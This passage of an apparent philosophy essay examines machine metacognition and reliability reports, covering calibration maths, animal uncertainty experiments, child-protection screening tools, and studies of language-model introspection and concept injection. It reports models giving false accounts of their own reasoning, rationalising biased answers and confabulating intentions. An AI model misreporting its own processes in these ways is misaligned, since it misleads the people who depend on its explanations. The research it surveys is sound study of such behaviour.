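$$\text{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-o_i)^2.$$

A lower score is better. A is off by 0.2 on its 80 right flags and by 0.8 on its 20 wrong ones, so its score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. The same calculation gives 0.07 for B.

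To see where B's advantage comes from, group the flags by the confidence they received. Let $n_k$ be the number of flags in group $k$, $c_k$ the confidence in them, $r_k$ the share of them that are right, and $r$ the share of all flags that are right. The Brier score then splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_k n_k(c_k-r_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}-\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_k n_k(r_k-r)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{r(1-r)}_{\text{overall uncertainty}}$$

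Both systems have a calibration error of zero and an overall uncertainty of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. They differ only in resolution, which is 0 for A and 0.09 for B. A has learned its general chances of success at a kind of task, but not how to adjust its confidence from one attempt to the next. Proust draws the same distinction for animals and people, who have to learn both.

Good resolution does not guarantee good calibration either. Suppose System C raises the same flags as B but reports 60 per cent where B reports 95, and 50 per cent where B reports 20. It ranks its flags in the same order as B, so its type-2 area is still 0.875, but its Brier score is about 0.19, worse than A's. A caseworker who knew how C behaved could still use its percentages to decide which flags to recheck, but they would mislead her if she took them literally.

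### Allowing for how hard the task is

One drawback of the type-2 area is that, according to *The future of metacognition research*, it depends partly on how good someone is at the task itself. Fleming and Lau illustrate this with a person who guesses between two answers on every trial. Half her guesses are right by luck, and she can't tell which ones by introspection, so it would be unfair to conclude that she is bad at metacognition.

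Meta-*d*′ is a measure designed to correct for this. The ordinary *d*′ measures how well someone separates two kinds of case, here neglected children and safe ones:

$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A and B each flag half of the 160 neglected children and 20 of the 840 safe ones, so both have a *d*′ of about 1.98. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* defines meta-*d*′ as the *d*′ that would produce the observed type-2 curve if the confidence ratings added no noise or imprecision. Dividing meta-*d*′ by *d*′ gives metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 1 means a person's confidence uses all the evidence behind her answers, and a lower ratio means some of that evidence is lost. To calculate the ratio for A and B, we would also need their confidence about the 900 reports that each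 did not flag.

Efficiency is a fairer measure than the type-2 area, but it doesn't show whether a system monitors itself. In theory, a program that computed its confidence directly from the evidence it used for its answer would score 1, because no information would be lost between the two. It would do as well as an ideal human subject even though it had no process for examining its own workings.

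### Self-monitoring or an estimate of the world

B can distinguish its right flags from its wrong ones. However, a flag is right exactly when the child is neglected, so the chance that the flag is right is the same as the chance that the child is neglected. A program could therefore report that its flag is 95 per cent likely to be right after estimating only how likely the child is to be neglected.

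Logistic regression works like this. It takes facts about a family, $x_1$ to $x_n$, multiplies each by a weight that it learned in training, and converts the sum into a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x_1+\dots+b_nx_n)}}$$

Every $x$ in the formula is a fact about the family, and $p$ is an estimate of what will happen to the family. No term in the formula represents the program or how the calculation went. This is a problem for Dorsch and Deroy's proposal to show the screener a second number. If the Allegheny tool's score out of 20 is a coarser version of $p$, printing $p$ beside the score would give the screener the same estimate twice.

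B's low figures could just be estimates of risk, although they may look more like self-doubt because it seems odd to raise a flag and then give it only a 20 per cent chance of being right. The office may want a flag whenever the risk is above 15 per cent, because missing a neglected child is much worse than a wasted visit. Alternatively, B might have two parts, one that rates the report and another that reruns the first part several times and lowers the confidence if the ratings vary. Both versions of B could produce identical figures, and therefore the same type-2 area and Brier score, although only the second checks its own work.

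### Animals that decline hard trials

Psychologists and philosophers have had a similar argument about animals. In 1995 the psychologist J. David Smith and others published an experiment with a dolphin named Natua, who had to give one response to a tone of 2,100 hertz and another to any lower tone. A third response let him skip the trial and move on to an easy one. He used it mostly for tones just below 2,100 hertz, which he could barely tell from the 2,100-hertz tone. On these trials he also swam hesitantly and waggled his head.

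Critics suggested that Natua had simply learned to avoid tones that seldom earned a reward. Smith, Jackson and Church (2019), in *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty*, reply that there was no distinct set of tones for him to avoid. He declined most often at about 2,085 hertz, roughly a ninth of a semitone from the high tone, and they think no known auditory system could recognise a tone that close to it as a separate sound. They compare him to someone in the shower who wonders whether the phone is ringing. That person doesn't know what he is hearing, rather than hearing a special maybe-ringing sound, and they think some higher-level process must then decide what to do.

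This is a good reply to the critics, but it doesn't show that Natua represented his own uncertainty. His tendencies to give the first and second responses may have been evenly balanced, and the balance itself may have caused the third.

Robert Hampton's experiment with macaques is more persuasive. The monkeys saw a picture, waited, and then chose whether to take a memory test on it. On some trials Hampton showed them no picture, and they declined the test far more often, although the wait was the same. When they chose to take the test after a long wait, they did well. As Crystal (2019) explains, an animal that can tell whether it remembers something should be more accurate on tests it chooses than on tests it has to take.

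Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, accept that these animals make flexible decisions but deny that the decisions are metacognitive. They argue that one process can control or monitor another without representing it. Attention controls perception, for example, but nobody thinks attention is a form of metacognition. On their view, a monkey with no picture in mind foresees that the test will go badly and prefers to skip it. Lacking the memory is enough for this, and the monkey need not be aware that it lacks it. Natua may similarly have foreseen that neither of his first two responses was likely to succeed.

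They support this with evidence about risk. Capuchin monkeys rarely skipped trials when they had to choose between two items, so that a guess would be right half the time. When they had six items to choose from, they began to skip hard trials. Carruthers and Williams also cite a study by Nicholson and colleagues, who gave human adults both a skipping task like the monkeys' and a task in which they reported their confidence in words. Performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated. Autistic participants did as well as the others at skipping but worse at reporting their confidence. Carruthers and Williams conclude that skipping is probably not metacognitive, though they concede that the results are also compatible with two separate kinds of metacognition.

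Proust thinks there are two kinds of metacognition, and that monitoring and controlling one's own thinking is enough for the procedural kind. On her account, its signals concern how the processing goes, such as how long an answer takes to arrive and how many alternatives come up, and not what the processing is about. She cites recordings from the brains of rats sorting odours, and how long the rats would wait for a reward before giving up and starting again. The rats sometimes chose rightly and sometimes wrongly when given the same mixture, and their willingness to wait varied with whether the choice was right. The mixture's reward history cannot explain this. A defender of the first-order reading could still say that the mixture smelled slightly different to the rat each time, and that the rat's estimate of the reward changed with the smell.

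Evidence that an animal's judgment of its memory can fail while the memory itself is intact is harder to explain in this way. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, report that monkeys with an impaired region of the prefrontal cortex behaved as if they did not know things that they did know. If animals skipped a test simply because they had no memory, an impairment that spared memory should not affect skipping. Carruthers and Williams might answer that the impairment affected how the monkeys judged risk. But Subias and colleagues also describe monkeys whose confidence was misled by indirect cues, such as how similar the pictures were, much as human confidence can be.

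For machines, the most important part of this dispute is Carruthers's complaint that Proust's definition makes metacognition trivial. He says that if a system only has to predict and monitor its own processes to be metacognitive, then the system that controls our muscles is metacognitive too. Proust replies that metacognition belongs to the whole agent and concerns cognitive tasks such as remembering. She adds that its signals reach the agent as conscious feelings, which the agent can use or ignore, whereas automatic monitoring controls the outcome directly.

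Dorsch and Deroy cannot easily use this reply. They take their analogy from Proust's theory, but the machines they describe have no feelings, so they need another way to distinguish quasi-metacognition from the monitoring in any thermostat. They could require that the signal be available to guide several different decisions rather than only trigger one fixed response. That would be a reasonable substitute, but a program that only printed its reliability score would not meet this requirement.

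### Four tests for a reliability report

Proust lists Hampton's rules for experiments on metacognition in animals. Among other things, the animal's second response must regulate its first and improve its results, and neither cues in the surroundings nor the animal's own outward behaviour may explain the second response. Engineers can also look inside a program and change it, so they can test some things more directly in a machine than in an animal.

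*Is the report about the single case?* An F1 score fails because it describes performance on a whole test set. System A also fails, because the figure it attaches to every flag would be the same whatever was in the file. The figure should vary between cases and tend to be higher when the system is right, as System B's does.

*Is it caused by the process it describes?* A separate program could learn from past files which ones the main program tends to get wrong, and its predictions might be as good as B's. A teacher can similarly predict her pupils' exam mistakes without looking at their work. If the main program rated the same file 18 on one run and 11 on the next, the separate program's prediction would be the same both times, whereas a report that came from the rating process itself could differ. Engineers could also disrupt the calculation halfway through without changing the file. If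 the ratings get worse and the confidence stays as high as before, the report probably comes from somewhere else. Demanding that no outside cue affect the report would be too strict, since people may rely on such cues when they judge their own knowledge, as Subias and colleagues point out.

The next question is *whether the report adds anything to the first-order estimate*. Take 200 reports to which a program gives a 30 per cent risk of neglect. Sixty of the children turn out to be neglected, so the estimate is calibrated. But 45 of them are among the 100 with complete files, and only 15 among the 100 with incomplete ones. A second figure that separated these groups would improve on the estimate. In symbols, a report $c$ adds to an estimate $p$ if

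$$P(\text{right}\mid p,c)\neq P(\text{right}\mid p).$$

A program may fail this test because its first-order process is already very good. Once developers teach it to account for missing records, the second figure becomes redundant. Even then, a separate figure could show how far an estimate might move with more information. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times and someone who has never seen it may both put the chance of heads at 50 per cent, but only the second should expect to learn much from a hundred more tosses. *Skill and self-knowledge* describes Fleming and Daw's model, in which human metacognition works closely with the first-order process but is distinct from it. A report that merely repeats $p$ has no such distinct source.

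The last question is whether the system acts on the report. Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?* gives the example of Watson, the IBM computer that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson calculated a confidence rating for its answers and used it to decide whether to press the buzzer. If the Allegheny tool displayed a reliability score, only the screener would act on it. The tool would then lack the sixth capacity on Dorsch and Deroy's own list, which requires that the machine's decisions result from its monitoring.

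System B would pass if it requested the missing school records whenever its confidence fell below 50 per cent, and then rated the family again. It would come closer to procedural metacognition if it also learned when to request them. For example, it might detect that its 95 per cent flags were now right only 70 per cent of the time and start requesting records more often. Carruthers and Williams would still not call this metacognition unless something in B represented B's own processing. A low figure can prompt a request even if it represents only the risk to the child.

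## What experiments show about self-monitoring in language models

A language model can answer a question and, when asked, state how sure it is. It produces both replies by the same kind of process. Developers first train the model to predict the next words in text, then train it to give answers people want. The text includes many people who are certain of their own names but unsure of the capital of Burkina Faso. A model could learn from this which questions people find hard and express doubt about those without examining its own workings. This learned-report explanation is the main alternative to the claim that language models have metacognition.

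Besides calibration, researchers have studied access (whether a model's reports about itself depend on its internal states) and control (whether it uses an estimate of its own ability to decide what to do). Success at one of these three does not imply success at another.

### Calibration

The best-known early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), came from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It tested models with up to 52 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The probability that the largest models assigned to a letter roughly matched how often that letter was right. Both accuracy and this match, called calibration, got worse when one of the options was replaced with "none of the above".

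Kadavath and colleagues also had models answer open questions, then showed each model its own answer and measured the probability it gave that the answer was true. These estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and they improved when the model first saw several of its other attempts. But as Kadavath and colleagues point out, whether an answer is true is a question about the world rather than about the model. The models could not tell their own answers from answers that someone else had written.

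In a further experiment that came closer to testing self-knowledge, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. A model trained to do this on trivia could partly predict which arithmetic and programming problems it would solve, although the probabilities it gave were often wrong. It also gave appropriately higher probabilities when it received a document about the topic. The researchers acknowledged that a model might be learning how hard a question is in general, not whether it knows the answer, so they compared two models of similar ability that had been trained on different texts. Each predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's.

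More recent models are not always better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares leading models' stated confidence on a private set of multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103, and tended to be underconfident. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Someone who always stated 50 per cent confidence would score 0.25 on the version of the Brier score described earlier. Two models did better than the human tester, but one person is a weak basis for comparison.

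*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports a more worrying pattern in GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. In the "buried" condition, it gave 118 answers with a confidence of 90 or more. Its average confidence in these was 98.4 per cent, but only 81.4 per cent were right. Sol resembles System A in the previous section, which gave every flag the same confidence, but System A's figure was accurate on average. Sol gave five other answers a confidence between 60 and 89, and four of them were wrong. Its lower figures may therefore have been informative, but they were too rare to be much use. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier condition and mildly overconfident in the buried one.

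Models can also forecast their success at problems nobody has solved. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and estimate its probability of settling each one. After an audit removed 13, the model attempted the other 87. For a random pair of one conjecture it settled and one it did not, there is about a 71 per cent chance that it had given the settled one a higher probability.

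Sol Ultra could not have found the answers to these questions in its training text, but that text contains mathematicians' remarks about which problems look approachable. An experienced mathematician might forecast a colleague's success equally well. Showing that the forecasts drew on self-knowledge would require comparing them with another model's forecasts of Sol Ultra's success.

Poor calibration is also ambiguous, because developers may have trained a model to sound surer than its own estimates warrant. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual tests reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so admitting ignorance never pays. If a wrong answer instead costs three points, a guess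 with probability $p$ of being right earns on average

$$p-3(1-p)=4p-3,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.75. Kalai and colleagues want the designers of existing tests to change their scoring in this direction, which they think would do more good than adding new tests for false statements.

If they are right, a confident mistake does not show that a model had no internal sign of uncertainty. More frequent admissions of ignorance would not show that it had begun to monitor itself either, since a model could learn to say "I don't know" to the kinds of question on which it usually loses points.

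### Whether the confidence is about the model itself

If Claude predicts that it can answer a question and Gemini predicts that it can't, Claude should tend to do better on that question, provided both predictions draw on self-knowledge. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) tested this on 20 models with six sets of questions, which covered general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. It found almost no relation between which model was more confident and which did better, and the slight relation it did find disappeared after accounting for some models being better overall. A Claude model's judgements about itself matched a Gemini model's performance about as well as they matched its own.

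The models largely agreed about which factual questions were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. Their shared judgments of difficulty were most accurate for questions they all found trivial or impossible. The agreement is roughly what the learned-report explanation predicts, since models that learn from similar texts should form similar ideas of what is hard.

Mathematics at first looked like an exception, because reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, seemed to have some knowledge of their own abilities. But when the researchers asked these models whether they could solve a problem, the models tried to solve it. Moran and Whiting do not count this, because they are looking for the ability to assess one's capabilities without using them. That seems too strict, since the student described by Nelson and Narens also finds out whether she knows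 a date by trying to recall it.

The study may also have missed some self-knowledge because the models could answer only yes or no, so a model that was 55 per cent sure might give the same answer as one that was 95 per cent sure. Moran and Whiting found that a simple statistical program predicted success better than the models' own yes-or-no judgements on three of the six sets. The program used surface features of the reasoning that the models wrote before judging their confidence, so this reasoning apparently contained information about their chances that the models did not use.

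*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict both their own correctness and each other's. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. This might have been because Qwen knew more of the answers, so the researchers repeated the experiment without showing the models the answers either had given. They still found little sign that a model had private knowledge of how likely it was to be right.

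The evidence is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations. It predicted its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, so the first model seems to have used information that the records did not contain. However, it may have got that information by running the process that would produce the behaviour. Similarly, a person can predict whether they will laugh at a joke by telling it to themselves and noticing whether they laugh, without knowing anything about their sense of humour.

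### Reporting internal states

Models sometimes give false accounts of how they reached an answer. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, it got the right answer using several internal mechanisms, including one that responds to sums near 92. When asked how it had done the sum, it described steps it had not used. According to *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 could not detect how long its own reasoning was.

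Accurate self-reports can also be misleading. Language models choose each word with some randomness, and a setting called temperature determines how much. Comsa and Shanahan found that a model could correctly judge its own temperature after writing a sentence. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) reports that when other researchers repeated this with more varied requests, a model asked for "a crazy sentence" often reported a high temperature even when they had set it low. Other models could judge the temperature just as well from the same request and sentence, so the model that wrote the sentence was apparently judging it as any reader might.

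Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, tried to test access to internal states more directly. Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The researchers recorded the activations that short sentences describing moral and immoral behaviour produced in Llama and Qwen models. They then chose one pattern of activation and labelled each sentence 1 or 0 depending on how strongly it produced that pattern. After seeing a series of labelled sentences, a model had to label a new one.

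The models became more accurate as they saw more examples, and did best when the pattern corresponded to whether the sentence described something immoral. They could also shift their activations towards a label when asked, though much less when the researchers supplied the sentence than when the models wrote their own. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor and control a small part of their internal activity.

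In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) show that a model could do the labelling without any such access. One sentence was "I told my baby I hated her when she cried", and if the sentences labelled 1 are all about cruelty, a model can label this one from its meaning. Singh and colleagues therefore scrambled the moral labels before using them to choose a pattern, so that the pattern no longer had a recognisable meaning. The model's accuracy then fell almost to the level it would reach by always giving the more common label. For other patterns, a simple classifier that saw only the words did at least as well as the model. The original experiment shows that models can learn a rule from examples, but it does not show that they have such access.

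### Detecting an injected concept

A better test changes something inside the model that a reader of the conversation could not know about. Lindsey (2026) did this with several of Anthropic's models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To find the activations that represent a concept such as dust, he recorded a model's activations when it was about to talk about dust and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into it, added the "dust" activations on some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

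Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model first said that it noticed a thought and then identified the concept. If it had written "dust" before reporting a thought, it might have inferred from its own text that something was wrong. When concepts were injected at the most effective strength and place in the network, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice an injected thought. Injecting concepts also did not make it say yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

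In one odd failure, after Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", the model denied noticing anything but added that the ocean remained calm. When he did not explain the experiment and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 out of 50 replies suggested introspection.

Learning to imitate reports in training text cannot explain the successes. A model could learn from that text to describe a thought as "a gentle intrusion", but not that Lindsey had injected the concept "dust" on a particular trial. Lindsey thinks that descriptions like "a gentle intrusion" may be embellishments, and that only the detection and naming of the concept have been shown to be based on the model's internal states.

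Other researchers have found similar effects in models whose parameters are public, including Qwen-32B and two larger models (*Latent Introspection*, 2026). The effects depend heavily on the instructions. A document about introspection reduced Llama-70B's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, whereas a similar document helped Qwen-32B.

Singh and colleagues accept that detecting an injection requires access to something internal, but they doubt that it requires the model to represent its own state. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone has changed my activations" and "something is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials. They therefore added trials in which they left the activations alone and pushed the model towards a concept through the wording of the prompt. Four models with public parameters often reported an injection on these trials too, even though the instructions explained the difference.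 Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude model that Lindsey used, so its reports may be more discriminating.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect that something is wrong without being able to identify the injected concept. That can't fully explain Lindsey's result, because he required the model to name the concept. But two simple mechanisms together might explain it. The first would respond to anything unusual, and through the second, the injected activations would make the model likely to say the word for the concept. Neither would have to represent a thought as a thought. Carruthers and Williams made a similar point about monkeys. A higher success rate would not answer this objection. Singh and colleagues think researchers will have to look for a separate monitoring process inside the model.

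Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to ordinary use. He put an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model usually said that the word was an accident. If he had also injected the concept of bread before that point in the conversation, the model was more likely to say that it had meant the word, and it made up a reason for using it. Injecting the concept after the reply did not have this effect, so the model's answer depended on its activations before the word appeared. It might have been checking whether those activations made the word likely, without representing them as an intention. The experiment also shows that a model's account of its own intentions can easily be wrong.

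In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) investigate which internal states a model can report. For each word, they find an activation pattern that tends, across many contexts, to make the model say that word later. They call the collection of these patterns the J-space. In one experiment, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the reply, the pattern for soccer was active. When they replaced it with the pattern for rugby, the model named rugby.

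The researchers then split the model's representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space, which accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of its variance, and the part outside. When they swapped one concept for another using only the part inside, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping only the part outside had this result in 5 per cent of trials, and in none once they stopped the swap from affecting the J-space. The model's reports therefore depend on a small portion of its internal states.

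This is the best evidence of access so far, but it does not show metarepresentation. Gurnee and colleagues found the J-space by looking for patterns that lead to words, and a pattern that makes a model say "soccer" may represent only soccer. Two of their results do hint at metarepresentation. When they told a model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied an unrelated sentence, the active patterns included "imagine" and "thoughts" as well as "orange". When a model failed to suppress a thought as instructed, "damn" appeared. The first result could be an echo of the instruction. The second is harder to dismiss, though it could reflect the many accounts in training data of people failing to suppress a thought.

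### Acting on confidence

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) gives language models a choice like the one Hampton gave his monkeys, instead of asking them how sure they are. In his Delegate Game, a model can answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate, after seeing how well the teammate did on similar questions. The model's goal is for the team to get as many right as possible. Ackerman tested separately which questions each model could answer, so he could check whether it delegated the ones it would get wrong.

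A model might do this by passing on questions that merely look hard, so Ackerman controlled for features such as the question's topic and length. In 17 models from 2024 and 2025, the remaining correlation between getting a question right in the earlier test and choosing to answer it was never higher than 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. In the models that also provide the probabilities they assign to possible answers, uncertainty in the earlier test predicted these choices rather better, and the highest correlation was almost 0.5.

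These results are some evidence of control, but the learned-report explanation accounts for much of what the models did. Ackerman also asked the models what share of college-educated people would know each answer. Together with the surface features, these estimates often predicted a model's choices at least as well as its own earlier performance did. Some features misled the models. For example, several passed more often on questions with numerical answers, although they answered these more accurately than average. They were perhaps behaving like a person who finds numbers hard.

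The models' choices about when to hand a question to a teammate seldom helped the team. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Some models rarely handed over a question, even to a teammate that had made no mistakes. These models may have had a usable signal of their own uncertainty but also a trained habit of answering.

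In Ackerman's other experiment, the Second Chance Game, he told a model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong and asked for a different one, without showing it the earlier answer. To avoid repeating itself, the model had to work out what it would have answered. In a comparison version, he said only that the earlier answer had been lost. Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but at best about half as much as they should have. For three OpenAI models, he ruled out that they were choosing at random, picking implausible answers or just becoming less consistent.

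These three models seem able to anticipate their own answers and steer away from them. A model could do this by starting to compute its usual answer and then suppressing it. The control that Ackerman measures is useful, but it does not require the model to represent the answer as something it believes.

Models can also detect a problem without acting on it. *AbstentionBench* (2025) includes mathematical and scientific problems that its designers altered so that they have no answer, and finds that reasoning models do badly on them. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) argues that such models can detect that a question is unanswerable but fail to abstain. In Nelson and Narens's terms, this would be monitoring without control. A caseworker would get a confident answer even though the system could have warned her that the question was unanswerable.

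### Moral questions without an answer key

All the calibration experiments described above used questions that researchers could mark. Moral verdicts can be harder to mark. Suppose a child-protection office asks a model whether to take a boy away from a mother who loves him but often drinks, and the model advises against it and states 80 per cent confidence. To check the model's calibration, the office would have to collect the cases in which it was 80 per cent confident and count how many of its verdicts were right, but experienced caseworkers might disagree about which verdicts were right.

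One could instead measure calibration by how many people agree with the model. It would be calibrated if 80 per cent of people shared the verdicts it gave with 80 per cent confidence, but in a society where most people approved of slavery, a model could have met this standard by approving of it too. Alternatively, the model could state its confidence only on matters of fact, such as whether the mother will stop drinking. That would be useful, but it leaves out how much the boy's attachment to her should count, which may be what the caseworkers disagree about.

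Researchers can test access and control without agreeing on the right answer. If the model's stated reason for advising against removal is the boy's attachment to his mother, they can change that fact and see whether the advice changes. They have reason to check because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* reports, when Turpin and colleagues asked models to explain answers that a bias had influenced, the models generally gave rationalisations and did not mention the bias.

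Few tests of morality in language models have examined self-monitoring. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar observe in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models can match human judgements. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities propose testing moral competence separately from moral performance. Moral performance is producing morally appropriate output, and moral competence is doing so on the basis of morally relevant considerations. According to UAB, the university of one of the researchers, they explain why current tests cannot prove competence and set out a roadmap for tests that could. They think testing competence matters before anyone relies on a model to decide, for example, who should receive an organ transplant, because competence is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well when used on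 a large scale.

Nobody can test a model on every case it will meet, so it matters how the model reaches its answers. Two models might give the same acceptable advice about a hundred transplants, one because it considers how urgently each patient needs an organ and the other because it favors patients with longer files, who happened to be the more urgent ones. They would give different advice about an urgent patient with a short file. A tester could detect this difference by varying urgency and file length separately.

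The *Nature* definition of moral competence does not require that a system be able to recognise moral considerations as moral and act on them for that reason. An insurer's program might respond to a patient's risk of death only because deaths are expensive, and so base its output on a morally relevant consideration without recognising it as one. A model could also meet the definition without being able to report what influenced it, so moral competence in this sense does not require metacognition.

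The explanation that a model learned its reports from text is also less damaging here. Even if a model learned that suffering matters from text, it might still give suffering the right weight in a new case. But it might also talk about the boy's attachment to his mother while its advice depended on something else.

Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state certain ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour. Patterns for words such as "honest" and "integrity" became active in the relevant situations, and when the researchers removed these patterns, most of the improvement disappeared.

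The model's ethical vocabulary therefore had some influence on its behaviour, which agreement with human verdicts could not have shown. It is less clear that the model recognised honesty as a moral consideration, because the pattern for "honest" may have cued the kind of behaviour that usually goes with the word. The researchers also chose the principles, and the same technique could presumably implant worse ones.

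## Whether reported reliability can take the place of trust

Dorsch and Deroy's proposal does not require a machine that recognises moral considerations. They think that if a program such as the Allegheny tool reports how reliable each of its scores is, the screener will know when to follow it and will not need to trust it. Whether they are right depends on how much she can learn from these reliability reports and on how people respond to them.

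### What a score leaves out

Critics have replied that developers measure a program's reliability on past cases, and the next case is never exactly like them. A screener who learns that the tool is usually right should still ask how old those cases were, whether they included many families like the one she is considering, and whether anyone tested the tool on callers who were trying to mislead it.

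Suppose developers test the tool on 1,000 reports. It is correct for 828 of the 900 families who have lived in the county for years, and for 60 of the 100 families who arrived recently and have few local records. Its overall accuracy is almost 89 per cent. That figure is correct, but it would badly mislead a screener dealing with a new arrival, for whom the tool is right only 60 per cent of the time.

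Someone also has to choose which figures to report. The county could publish the overall accuracy, the accuracy for each group or the F1 score, and each would give a different impression of the same tool. The critics call bias in this choice "second-level bias", because it affects how people evaluate a program rather than what the program does. It can be hard to detect, since every published figure may be true.

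General-purpose models raise a further problem because nobody can measure how reliable they are at everything people ask of them. A hospital can measure how well a language model diagnoses a particular disease, but such models are useful largely because they can do tasks that nobody prepared them for. A good score on a standard set of questions gives only a rough idea of how a model will do on a new task. Dorsch and Deroy advise against using machines on tasks they have not been trained for. The critics doubt that people will follow this advice, partly because it isn't always obvious when the stakes are high. Someone might ask a chatbot to shorten a letter to the child-protection office and not notice that it has cut the most important sentence.

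The problem with general-purpose models doesn't refute Dorsch and Deroy, who restricted their argument to systems trained on cases with a known right answer. But the points about novelty and choice apply even to the Allegheny tool. New cases can differ from past cases with known outcomes, and knowing those outcomes doesn't determine which summary of them the screener should see.

### Whether a morally competent machine would help

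The critics conclude only that morally trustworthy machines might be of some use once we have learned all we can from the scores, not that we need them. If a screener suspects that a score measures the wrong thing, knowing that the machine is at least sensitive to moral norms might reassure her. The critics accept that she could instead trust the engineers, lawyers and regulators who chose the score, or consider how well courts and competitive markets expose bad scores.

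Moral competence would do little to help the families who arrived recently. The machine cannot detect that it is less reliable for one group until someone compares the two. After that, an ordinary program can show the screener the correct reliability figure.

A machine that understood why the scores matter might do more about a problem that nobody foresaw. Suppose a hospital changes how it records injuries, so that sprained wrists appear in the tool's data as fractures. A conscientious colleague who noticed the sudden run of fractures would mention it, even if no rule required it. A simpler program could report anything unusual, but it would probably flag so much that someone would have to decide which oddities could hurt a family. The machine that understood the scores might be better at deciding that.

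However, the screener would need evidence that the machine was morally competent. That evidence would presumably come from tests, and she could question them as she could the reliability score, since they too would use past cases that someone had chosen. Evidence about people has the same problem to some extent, but we have a great deal of experience of people, and they can check one another. A county can hire an auditor who uses different cases from the developer's, and can replace that auditor if she is careless. For now, people and institutions seem much better placed than machines to fill the gap.

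A screener can rely on a tool without trusting it, but only if she can trust the people who tested it and chose what to tell her. Scientists depend on each other in a similar way. According to Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, philosophers of science largely accept that scientists who cannot check each other's contributions need trust as well as reliance, and that such trust is possible only between agents who can be held accountable. Koskinen thinks AI creates a problem for this view, because some of the systems scientists now use are opaque to everyone. An official who vouches for a screening tool may likewise be unable to say how it reached a score, though she can still answer for how she tested it.

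### Experiments with confidence scores

Dorsch and Deroy also appeal to experiments. They cite *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) as having found that reliability scores both made decisions more accurate and helped people calibrate their reliance. The paper reports an improvement in calibration but none in accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more, first making a prediction and then choosing between it and a program's. Half of the participants also saw the program's confidence, expressed as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. Those who did not see the confidence chose the program about equally often whatever it was. Those who saw it chose the program more often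 when it was above 80 per cent, even if they had to choose without seeing the program's prediction. But their final predictions were no more accurate than the other participants'.

The researchers suggest that the program and the participants tended to find the same cases hard. On average, participants were right 65 per cent of the time on their own and the program 75 per cent, and the program did better at every level of confidence. Participants therefore had good reason to doubt the program when it was unsure, but their own answers to those cases were even less likely to be right.

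Suppose a program reports 90 per cent confidence in half of its answers and 60 per cent in the other half, and both figures are accurate. Dana and Eli are each right 70 per cent of the time on their own. Dana finds the same cases hard as the program does, while Eli does equally well on both halves.

| | Right when the program reports 90% | Right when it reports 60% | Result of always following the program | Result of following whoever is likelier to be right |
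|---|---|---|---|---|
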